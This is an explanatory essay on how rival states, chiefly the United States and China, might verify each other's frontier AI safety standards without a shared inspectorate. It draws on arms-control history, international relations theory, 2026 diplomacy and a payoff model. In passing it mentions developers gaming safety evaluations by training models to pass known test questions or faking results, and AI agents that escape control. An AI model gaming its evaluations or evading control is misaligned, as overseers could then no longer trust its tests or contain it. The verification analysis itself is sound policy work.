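# How rival states could verify frontier AI safety standards without a shared institution

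## What it means to verify a rival's AI safety standards

International agreements on dangerous technology usually need a way for each party to check whether the others are complying. States have worked on such methods for nuclear weapons for more than fifty years, but the work on artificial intelligence (AI) is recent and much of it is still theoretical. Verification matters most for the United States and China, which lead in AI and distrust each other.

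Consider a rule that the two might agree on. Before a company releases a frontier AI model widely, it must test how far the model would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction, and it must deal with any unmanageable risk that the tests bring to light. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, give this as an example of a rule that states might want to check. Now a Chinese company releases a new model, and Beijing declares that the company ran the tests and that the model passed. How could Washington know? (Beijing would have the same difficulty with an American company.)

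The cheapest method is to sign up as a customer and test the public product. Baker and colleagues list several limits of this approach. It would miss uses that never reach the public, such as a large operation for cyber attacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and fake the results. A model's behaviour alone also does not show what caused a fault. If a model helps with weapons, its safeguards may have been inadequate, or somebody may have trained them away. A test after release cannot show that the developer also tested the model before release.

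Washington could ask a rival state's AI company for its test report. The report would show that someone tested a model, but not that it is the model now on sale, or that the company has no untested model that it runs for the army. The remaining option is to ask for the model itself, but no government would agree to that, because a copy would give Washington all of the model's capabilities.

### The technical terms

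Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a rule for frontier AI covers different models each year.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers make a model from data, algorithms and compute. The data are the text and other media from which the model learns. The algorithms are the code that turns data into a model. Compute is the computing work this takes, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Specialised processors called AI chips do this work, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres.

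In training, the chips process data and adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output fits the data well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. After this initial training, developers fine-tune the model, using smaller rounds of training to shape its behaviour more closely. Running the finished model to do work, such as answering users, is called inference. A set of chips' workload is the job it is doing at a given moment, whether training or inference.

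The stages differ greatly in the chips and money they require. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, while modifying a large model with published weights, or running it on a small scale, cost only thousands of dollars. Training a frontier model therefore leaves a large footprint, but using it afterwards may leave almost none unless the owner offers it to the general public.

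An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For the weapons rule, evaluators would try to measure how much more a would-be weapon-maker could do with the model than without it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are still limited, and this restricts what any check can achieve. If the agreed test misses a danger, that danger remains even when a state proves beyond doubt that it ran the test.

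### Verification, monitoring, enforcement and trust

A safety standard is a stated requirement for how developers build, test, secure or release a frontier model. Verifying one means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party meets it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is following the rules. This confidence is a matter of degree. In 1988 testimony quoted by Harack and colleagues, US Secretary of State George Shultz defended a new nuclear missile treaty whose checks he thought were good enough, while acknowledging that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

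Monitoring means collecting information without judging it. A satellite can photograph a data centre and a meter can record its power use, but someone must still decide whether the readings match what the owner declared. Harack and colleagues treat monitoring as part of verification. Separating the two is useful when rivals have no common judge, because they may have the same readings but disagree about what they mean.

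Enforcement follows a finding and can include sanctions, export controls, or an end to one's own restraint. An investigation usually comes between the two. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends following up a suspicion first and acting only on a confirmed violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, but leaves enforcement to states, referring apparent violations to them mainly through the UN Security Council. In AI, verification and enforcement can overlap, because engineers could build hardware that both detects and blocks forbidden workloads. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such devices and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them for enforcement.

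A state can verify a rival's standards without trusting its intentions, but both states must trust the instruments used. Each side therefore has to be able to examine the cameras, chips and code the evidence depends on.

A 2003 UN handbook, which Harack and colleagues follow, gives verification three purposes: detecting violations, deterring them, and allowing an honest party to show that it is honest. Deterrence depends on how likely a violation is to be discovered in time. Let G be what a state gains from a violation that nobody discovers in time, L what it loses if somebody does, and p the probability of timely discovery. The state should expect to lose by cheating when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, that is, when p is greater than G/(G + L). The chance of discovery therefore has to exceed 50 percent if the gain equals the loss, and 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss.

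This helps to explain why states have accepted very different levels of proof. Harack and colleagues write that governments took decades to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would not agree to it until they had solved verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see frontier AI as decisive for their security, they will presumably want strict verification, as they did for chemical weapons.

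Discovering a violation counts towards p only if it happens in time. In nuclear verification, the time a state would need to make a weapon affects how often inspectors must visit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same idea to a pause in frontier development between two countries, one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because its stock of chips has kept growing. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not estimate any real country's position, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a pause stops research but not chip purchases. The time may be shorter still for the weapons rule, because discovering a violation after a company has published an untested model's weights cannot undo the release.

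### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Inspectors can count and measure missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms treaties. Under some treaties, each side relied on its own satellites and presumably on spies. Under others, each side also declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other side sent inspectors to check the declaration, mostly with simple measurements. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Shultz was defending, experts developed equipment that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off.

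Trained people on both sides could confirm such readings against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no equivalent measurement can detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

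Verification is even harder because model weights can be copied. Unlike a country that destroys a missile, a company that deletes a model may still have its weights on a few storage drives, and no inspector can watch every drive. Harack and colleagues call it extremely difficult to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied a set of data, and the same applies to weights.

An AI chip will run whatever its owner loads onto it, so the same data centre can serve a shopping assistant in the morning and a military planner in the afternoon. Satellite images show roughly how large the site is but reveal little about its workload. They are therefore less useful here than in the Cold War, when states verified every nuclear arms agreement before 1987 by unilateral means of this sort alone. Harack and colleagues conclude that verifying rules on how states develop and use AI requires the cooperation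 of the inspected state, with satellites and intelligence in a supporting role.

Secrecy makes cooperation difficult. An inspector counting missiles at a base might also learn about the base's weak points. In AI, what is being inspected is often itself the secret, since competitors most want to steal weights, training data and code. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the inspecting side has secrets too. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions in advance can train the model to pass. Each party therefore wants to run the check without revealing its secrets to the other.

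The difficulty, however, lies mostly in checking what runs on the hardware. A person who walks through a data centre sees the building's layout, the racks and the cables, and Harack and colleagues think it exceedingly unlikely that the unaided senses would pick up anything highly sensitive there. States may therefore find hardware checks easier to accept than missile checks were.

With AI, as with nuclear weapons, a state can show what it has far more easily than it can show that it has nothing else. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities. According to Baker, it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and the strongest version has no known major failure. An AI agreement also needs to distinguish between chip use that a party has declared and chip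 use that it has not. Even perfect tests of every declared model provide little assurance if an untested model is running elsewhere.

### What makes checking possible

*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says it helps a verifier to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Locating the chips is the most promising place to start, because large-scale AI requires a lot of physical infrastructure. By Baker and colleagues' definition, it takes thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Those chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. They also come from very few suppliers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

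Harack and colleagues think somebody could build a cyber weapon with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas even a middling AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train in 2025.

A country has a limited number of AI chips, so the more of them it can account for, the fewer it could have used in secret. Suppose it owns a million chips and can show what 950,000 of them were used for last year. At most 50,000 of the known chips could have been used for anything secret. That is still enough for a large training run, so the country would have to account for well over 95% of its chips. This accounting also covers only the chips the verifier knows about.

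The public record falls short of that standard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with spies or a right to inspect should do better.

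This approach gets harder over time. Chips improve and algorithms become more efficient, so a given capability needs less hardware each year, and small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back any particular capability for ever. They see its role as overseeing the frontier, so that others can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

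Much of the equipment for checking workloads confidentially is also unfinished, including parts of the six layers of checks that the same paper proposes. Scher and Thiergart argue that wider access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. Rival states would have to agree to that access, which may or may not be easier than finishing the technology.

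### The work of a shared institution

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance. Better technology improves the checking but does not supply the institution.

A shared institution is a standing body whose authority all the parties accept, and the IAEA is the usual model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the agency's tools might offer AI governance. As Baker describes the IAEA's routine, states first declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then take measurements and keep the declared sites under surveillance. They also investigate suspect sites elsewhere, often on a tip from a national intelligence agency. An equivalent body for AI would turn broad promises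 into precise rules, revise them as the technology changed, carry out inspections, and assess the evidence. It would also have to keep the secrets it learned, especially from the inspected state's rivals.

No body with these powers exists for AI, and talks between Washington and Beijing have not created one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves to future research how such a body would divide power among nations and handle disputes over non-compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that only some past security agreements set up institutions to monitor and verify, while others relied on voluntary compliance, and the two Cold War powers checked each other's missiles through their own national agencies.

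Rivals without a common inspectorate must therefore divide an inspectorate's work among themselves. They first have to judge whether states in a divided world will cooperate on such terms, and whether the benefits of a verifiable agreement outweigh its drawbacks. If they do, the states need to write rules specific enough for evidence to show whether each side is complying, and agree on who collects that evidence. Someone must then account for the chips, including hidden ones, and confirm safety test results without exposing the model. Governments will need the few companies that build frontier AI to take part. The parties must also decide in advance how to respond to an incident or suspected breach, and how either may withdraw.

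## What "multipolarity without multilateralism" predicts, and what states have done

"Multipolarity without multilateralism" describes a world in which more states have power and fewer accept common rules. If that is the world today, states are unlikely to build an AI inspectorate or agree on a general treaty for one to enforce. Two rivals might still check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, so a verified AI agreement may still be possible.

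### Borrell's argument

Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief from 2019 to 2024, used the phrase "multipolarity without multilateralism" several times without claiming to have coined it. In *The EU in the multilateral system*, a speech to an online conference, Borrell (2020) said that a state that hopes to dominate will prefer bilateral deals to multilateral ones because bilateral deals give it more leverage. He counted AI among the fields with no solid multilateral agreement, and he expected each power to impose its own standards if nobody filled the gap.

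The longer version is EEAS's *Multipolarity without multilateralism*, a September 2023 post on Borrell's blog at the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic arm. It begins with the shift in wealth between 1990 and 2023, when the G7 countries' share of world output fell from 67 percent to less than 40 percent and China's rose from 1.6 to 18 percent. In Borrell's account, governments that once depended on the West now have alternatives, which they use to assert their own interests and values. No coalition of dominant powers can impose an order any more. Competing powers tend to neutralise each other, as Russia does with its veto in the UN Security Council, and states make bilateral deals instead of general rules. Borrell feared that the world would split into blocs for security, trade and technology, and that third countries would have to pick one.

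He calls this a paradox, because a game with more players ought to have stronger rules. Part of the paradox comes from his own argument. He says multipolarity arose partly because the system runs on bilateral deals rather than global rules, and then presents the loss of common rules as a consequence of multipolarity. To that extent the claim is true by definition. Only the narrower claim, that a wider spread of power makes agreement harder, could turn out to be false.

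Applied to AI, the argument implies that states will not agree on a general treaty and that the strongest will make bilateral deals instead. It also implies that AI will split into American and Chinese spheres with separate standards. Inspectors from one sphere would then have little access to the other.

Borrell did not think anyone could overhaul the world order while Washington and Beijing disagreed about it, so he proposed partial remedies. One is minilateralism, by which he means like-minded states making agreements on single issues, with more states joining over time. He names AI as a field where this could be useful, because international regulation of it is still weak. Requiring members to be like-minded is a problem for verification. Like-minded states could agree on AI safety rules fairly easily, but they would have the least need to inspect one another. An agreement between Washington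 and Beijing would be small, as minilateral agreements are, but its members would not be like-minded.

Borrell's other remedy is concerted unilateralism, modelled on the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Each state declares what it is ready to do, and the agreement consists largely of these declarations. Borrell admits that they clearly do not add up to enough for the climate. States choose their own targets under Paris, but their progress is checked through a shared institution. Article 13 of the agreement obliges them to report on it, and teams of outside experts review the reports under the UN climate convention. Rivals who applied the Paris method to AI without such an institution would be adopting the declarations without the checking.

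### The example of 1914

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is more pessimistic about the same trend. In an August 2026 interview with the Financial Times, also published in The Irish Times, he warned that a more multipolar world risked more competition and eventually confrontation unless global bodies adapted to it. He cited as evidence Europe before the First World War, which was multipolar and had no multilateral institutions of governance.

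This is a single case and a weak test of the claim. Several great powers had dominated Europe since 1815 with no standing political institution above them. The continent still had long periods without a war between great powers, including the four decades before 1914, when governments settled some crises at ad hoc conferences. As late as 1912 and 1913, ambassadors meeting in London kept a war in the Balkans from drawing in the great powers. Europe lacked a standing political institution in the peaceful years too, so its absence alone cannot explain why war came in 1914. An explanation also needs something that changed, such as tighter alliances, faster mobilisation plans or German fear of Russia's growing strength.

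Multipolarity with multilateralism also ended in war. Multipolar Europe had the League of Nations in 1939, but the League had by then become irrelevant. Guterres rejects the idea that the UN might go the same way. A defender of his view could reply that the League failed because great powers stayed out of it or left. This supports only the more modest claim that institutions help when the main rivals belong to them and use them, and it gives no reason to expect rivals to found one.

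Borrell and Guterres both spoke for organisations that depend on multilateral cooperation. Their accounts are political diagnoses, and neither said what evidence would prove him wrong.

### What the scholarship predicts

International relations scholars have studied these questions for decades, but the classic works do not discuss AI verification, so any prediction from them is an extrapolation.

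In *Multilateralism: The Anatomy of an Institution* (1992), John Ruggie defined multilateralism as coordination among three or more states on the basis of general principles, which set the right conduct for a class of actions regardless of who is involved. He objected to defining it by the number of participants alone. By his definition, a trade rule that gives every member the same tariff as the most favoured one is multilateral, but a set of separate deals is not, however many states it connects.

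General rules let states accept a rough balance of benefits over time, whereas bilateral bargains tend to require an even exchange each time. If Ruggie is right, the United States and China will trade like for like, such as one data centre visit for another. Each would resist a check that exposed it more than the other state, even if both would gain overall.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is about how states can cooperate once no dominant power organises them. Keohane assumes that governments are self-interested and argues that they often miss agreements that would benefit both sides, because neither has reliable information about the other. He compares this to the market for used cars, in which buyers will not pay a fair price for a good car because only the seller knows which cars are bad. International institutions help, even when they have no power to punish, by making behaviour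 easier to observe, making agreements easier to negotiate and giving states a reputation to lose.

Keohane also holds that institutions are easier to maintain than to found, and much of his evidence concerns institutions that date from the height of American dominance. AI has no institutions from that period to build on. His theory suggests that rivals with a real common interest will start by exchanging information, and that their promises of restraint will stay vague until that exchange works.

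Duncan Snidal's *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) argues that cooperation does not need a single dominant state. Let k be the smallest number of states that would gain by cooperating even if all the others benefited without contributing. When a few states are very large, k is small (it might be two for frontier AI), and the group can form without a hegemon or universal membership.

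Snidal himself supplied a complication in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). States that care about staying ahead of their rivals are less willing to cooperate, and this effect is strongest when there are only two of them, since any advantage for one is an equal disadvantage for the other. More participants dilute it. Washington and Beijing would thus be the easiest group to assemble and also the one in which rivalry does the most damage. (How much each could lose by a bad bargain is a question about payoffs, which depends on the particular agreement.)

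Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows whom to watch, depends little on allies, and can answer the other's moves by building up its own strength. Among several powers, a state may misjudge who threatens it or who will help. On this view, the number of powers was itself a danger in 1914, so the example Guterres uses to argue for institutions also supports a theory that gives them little weight.

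Waltz was still pessimistic about cooperation. In his theory, states worry about which of them will gain more, and they avoid depending on others. This suggests that two AI powers would watch each other closely by their own means and reach limited understandings at most. Each would also deny the other anything that adds to its strength, and would sometimes overreact.

### How many AI powers there are

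Waltz's prediction depends on having two powers, while Borrell and Guterres have several in mind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. Estimates for the European Union are around 5 percent.

Political scientists have a standard way to turn such shares into an effective number of players. They divide one by the sum of the squared shares. Here the sum is 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 0.59, which gives 1.7 players. The remaining 5 percent is scattered over many countries and hardly changes the result. A monopoly would give 1 and two equal powers would give 2, so AI measured by compute is somewhat short of bipolar, and not multipolar.

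These shares are rough because the dataset contains only machines that the researchers could identify, and owners in China have reasons not to publicise theirs. It also counts machines by location, although a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country. Compute is only one kind of power in AI. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the equipment that prints their finest features, so a state with few data centres may still be able to delay everyone else.

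Even so, the figures weaken one explanation for the lack of an AI agreement. Borrell's account relies on the difficulty of getting many players to agree, but in AI two governments could cover about 90 percent of the compute between them without waiting for 190 others to agree.

The last tenth would still be about two million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. The American company xAI said it trained its Grok 4 model in 2025 on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Anyone who could gather enough of the chips outside both countries could do several training runs of that size. A bilateral agreement would therefore need help from the countries where those chips are, or at least a promise by both parties not to train models there.

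The imbalance between the two complicates the like-for-like exchange that Ruggie's account leads us to expect. Suppose the United States has 100 large data centres and China has 20 of the same size. If each side may visit ten, Chinese inspectors see a tenth of American capacity and American inspectors see half of China's. If each side may visit half of the other's sites, the United States has to open 50 and China 10. Either government could call one of these rules equal and the other unfair.

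### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that they chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at the first meeting, in Beijing in May, and that both boards began work in September. These bilateral bodies manage commerce, and the two governments did not create an equivalent for AI until the autumn.

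In mid-September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with Beijing, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. The two countries held the talks in New York on 20 September, during trade consultations. China officially described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

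Xi then came to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official wordings side by side, and they match closely except that Washington uses "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, where Beijing uses "AI".

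The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more guarded statement from China's foreign ministry, which said that it respected the American wording. The difference would matter more in a treaty than in a press release, because a treaty's definition of the regulated technology determines which models the rules cover.

Neither measure restrains anyone. A promise to exchange views leaves nothing to verify except that the meeting took place, and an incident channel carries only what a government chooses to send. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi instead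 spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The possible agenda for later talks was more ambitious than the agreement. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported Bessent's suggestion that they could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On each topic, the two governments have a common interest against a third party, so they can share information more easily than they could about their own military programmes.

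Bessent came closest to describing a safety standard in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange might show American officials how Chinese evaluators test for biological weapons knowledge, but not whether a given company ran that test on a given model or what the result was. Sharing methods would still be a sensible first step, because governments that test in unrelated ways could not compare results. Keohane's theory predicts this kind of step, in which states share information before they accept restraint.

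The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, after a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

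Bessent did mention them the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

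An unwritten agreement is hard to verify because nobody can say exactly what it requires. Bessent described this one in two ways in the same interview. In the broader version, humans take part in any military decision an AI system makes. In the narrower one, no major military operation begins without human involvement. A drone that picks its own targets during an operation a general has approved would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the same question of whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

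The Czech report also notes that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower than the 2026 understanding, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, while the only evidence for the 2026 understanding is one American official's word. Neither includes a way to verify compliance, and it is hard to imagine one that a military would accept, since an inspector would have to observe how commanders give orders.

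On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

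Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. The two positions are compatible if he objects to general rules and bodies that many states share, but not to a bargain between two leaders. Borrell attributed that preference to strong states in 2020. It leaves room for verification if the two countries do it themselves.

Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin during the November trip. Their joint statement dealt with UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The newspaper does not list AI among the subjects. The leaders apparently treated nuclear weapons as a matter for all three countries but left AI to the United States and China.

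American and Chinese officers were meanwhile holding regular talks. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents involving ships and aircraft, but progress was slow and American officials disagreed among themselves. An agreement about software will probably take even longer, because software is harder to see and track than ships and aircraft.

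### Chip controls and the distillation dispute

During these talks, the United States continued to restrict China's access to compute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

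American companies could still sell China some chips under licence. The most advanced was the H200, which Bessent described as Nvidia's second tier. He said Chinese buyers were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He was the official defending the controls, so he had a reason to say this. Trump said on 20 November he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, though he conceded that China would then make its own.

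Waltz would expect this of two rivals, since each tries to limit the other's strength and its own dependence. But the same governments held the AI talks in the same week, so their rivalry does not show that cooperation is impossible. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

The controls could nevertheless make verification harder. A country's chips are easiest to count when they come from a few foreign suppliers with sales records. The more China relies on chips from its own factories, the more any count depends on information that only Beijing has. Limits on remote access may make verification easier, because enforcing them requires finding out who is renting chips abroad, which would help account for compute in third countries. But only the United States would have that information, and China would have no reason to trust it.

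Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he enforces that, more of the world's compute would be in the United States. An agreement between the United States and China would then depend less on third countries, but the imbalance between American and Chinese sites would grow.

A second dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model acquires some of the older model's abilities without its developer needing the older model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The evidence was in Anthropic's own records, and the American and Chinese governments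 have announced no joint procedure for judging such a charge.

Distillation complicates verification because evaluators and distillers both send a model many questions and keep the answers. An American company that fears distillation has reason to limit how many questions a Chinese evaluator may ask, and Beijing could then suspect that the company was hiding something. Any exchange of test access would need a limit that allows enough questions to judge a model's risks but too few to copy it. Such a limit may not exist for every kind of test.

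The events of 2026 fit several of the theories. Borrell predicted bilateral talks, but one would also expect them if k is two, and anyone who derives a prediction after the event can make it fit. The two governments' later conduct would be more informative. If they begin to exchange actual test results, and their promises become more specific as they do so, that would favour Keohane. If each let the other count its chips while export controls stayed in place, that would be evidence against Waltz, since each side would be giving its rival useful knowledge about its strength. If the dialogue continues for years and neither side reveals anything it would rather keep secret, Waltz will look right.

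### The wider forums

Many more governments discuss AI in other settings. The table lists the main ones and says whether each involves any verification between states.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI, created in August 2025 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Yearly assessments based on existing research, outside the military field | None |
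| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created in August 2025 | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Discussion and summaries | None |
| AI summits: Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Dozens of governments, with AI companies | Voluntary declarations and company pledges | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in July 2025 | Open to all states under the proposal | Cooperation on development and on common rules | None in the proposal |
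| Network of national AI institutes, launched in November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Shared testing methods and joint exercises | Joint tests of models, no checks on compliance |

The UN panel could still help a verified agreement. Rivals who disagree about whether a model is dangerous might accept a common summary of the science, as governments accept much of what the UN's climate panel reports. But the AI panel only assesses research, and has no right to enter a data centre or examine an unreleased model. The United States also voted against the appointment of its members, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026.

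China publicly takes the opposite line on the UN. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the dialogue with Washington in September and said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Beijing may still not want UN inspectors. In the 2020 speech, Borrell said that under China's approach to data, everyone "remains in control at home" within global rules. The same approach to AI would produce a universal body with very little access. Chinese support for such a body would have much the same effect on verification as American opposition to global bodies.

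At the 2023 Bletchley summit, the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. China also supported the Paris declaration of 2025, but the United States declined to sign it. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but the agreement left each company to judge whether it had kept the promise.

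Of these forums, the network of institutes has done the most practical work. Its members ran their first joint exercise in 2024 on an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download such a model, so the exercise avoided the problem of testing a secret one. China's absence limits the network further. The network is the group of like-minded states that Borrell recommended. It can develop good tests, but its members are not the states most likely to cheat one another.

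The G20, which includes both powers and most large economies, was due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the American hosts had cut back the agenda by July and that people involved described the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi. The hosts also left out the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to the Greek news site myportal.gr (*Τραμπ*). If these reports are right, a forum designed for broad agreement had become mainly a place for two leaders to meet, which is close to what Borrell described.

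### Commitments made at home

Concerted unilateralism would require each government to adopt its own safety commitments and present them within a common frame. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord that could serve as its part, signed by the Trump administration and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). On 3 December the companies met officials to set deadlines. By 31 December, each was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and they were to announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, along with a review of compliance by an independent committee of each company's board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these dates, citing a White House statement.

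The accord provides for more checking than anything the two governments have agreed with each other, but it does not yet give Beijing any evidence. Each company hires its own auditor, and the announced deadlines do not include a report to a foreign government. China would also have to make commitments that Americans could compare with these, and the November dialogue has not published a common format for the comparison. A simple format would be enough for each government to tell the other which tests its companies must run, who audits them and what happens when a model fails. Each would then know what the other claimed to be doing. To establish whether the claims were true, both sides would have to decide how much they were prepared to reveal.

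## Whether a verified agreement is worth signing

A government that lets a rival check its AI companies reveals some of what it knows. It will sign an agreement only if it expects both sides to keep their word and expects to be better off than in a race, even after revealing that information. Stronger checks make it easier to trust that both sides will comply, but they also reveal more, so the agreement is less likely to leave the government better off than a race would.

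### A worked example

In this example, two states, A and B, each choose between complying with a limit on frontier AI and racing without one. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without verification, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

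If the states check each other, each would catch cheating in time with probability p, and both would race after a discovery. Cheating then yields 5 − 4p on average, so complying is better only when p exceeds 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 whenever the gain from cheating equals the loss from discovery.

Inspection can also harm the inspected state's security, because inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Suppose this harm is 5p, since a check that catches more also reveals more. The agreement is then worth 3 − 5p to each state, which is better than racing only if p is below 0.4. A state that cheats under inspection suffers the same harm, so deterring it still requires p above 0.5, and no agreement is possible. If better methods reduce the harm to 3p, the limit rises to about 0.67, and an agreement is possible with any p between 0.5 and 0.67.

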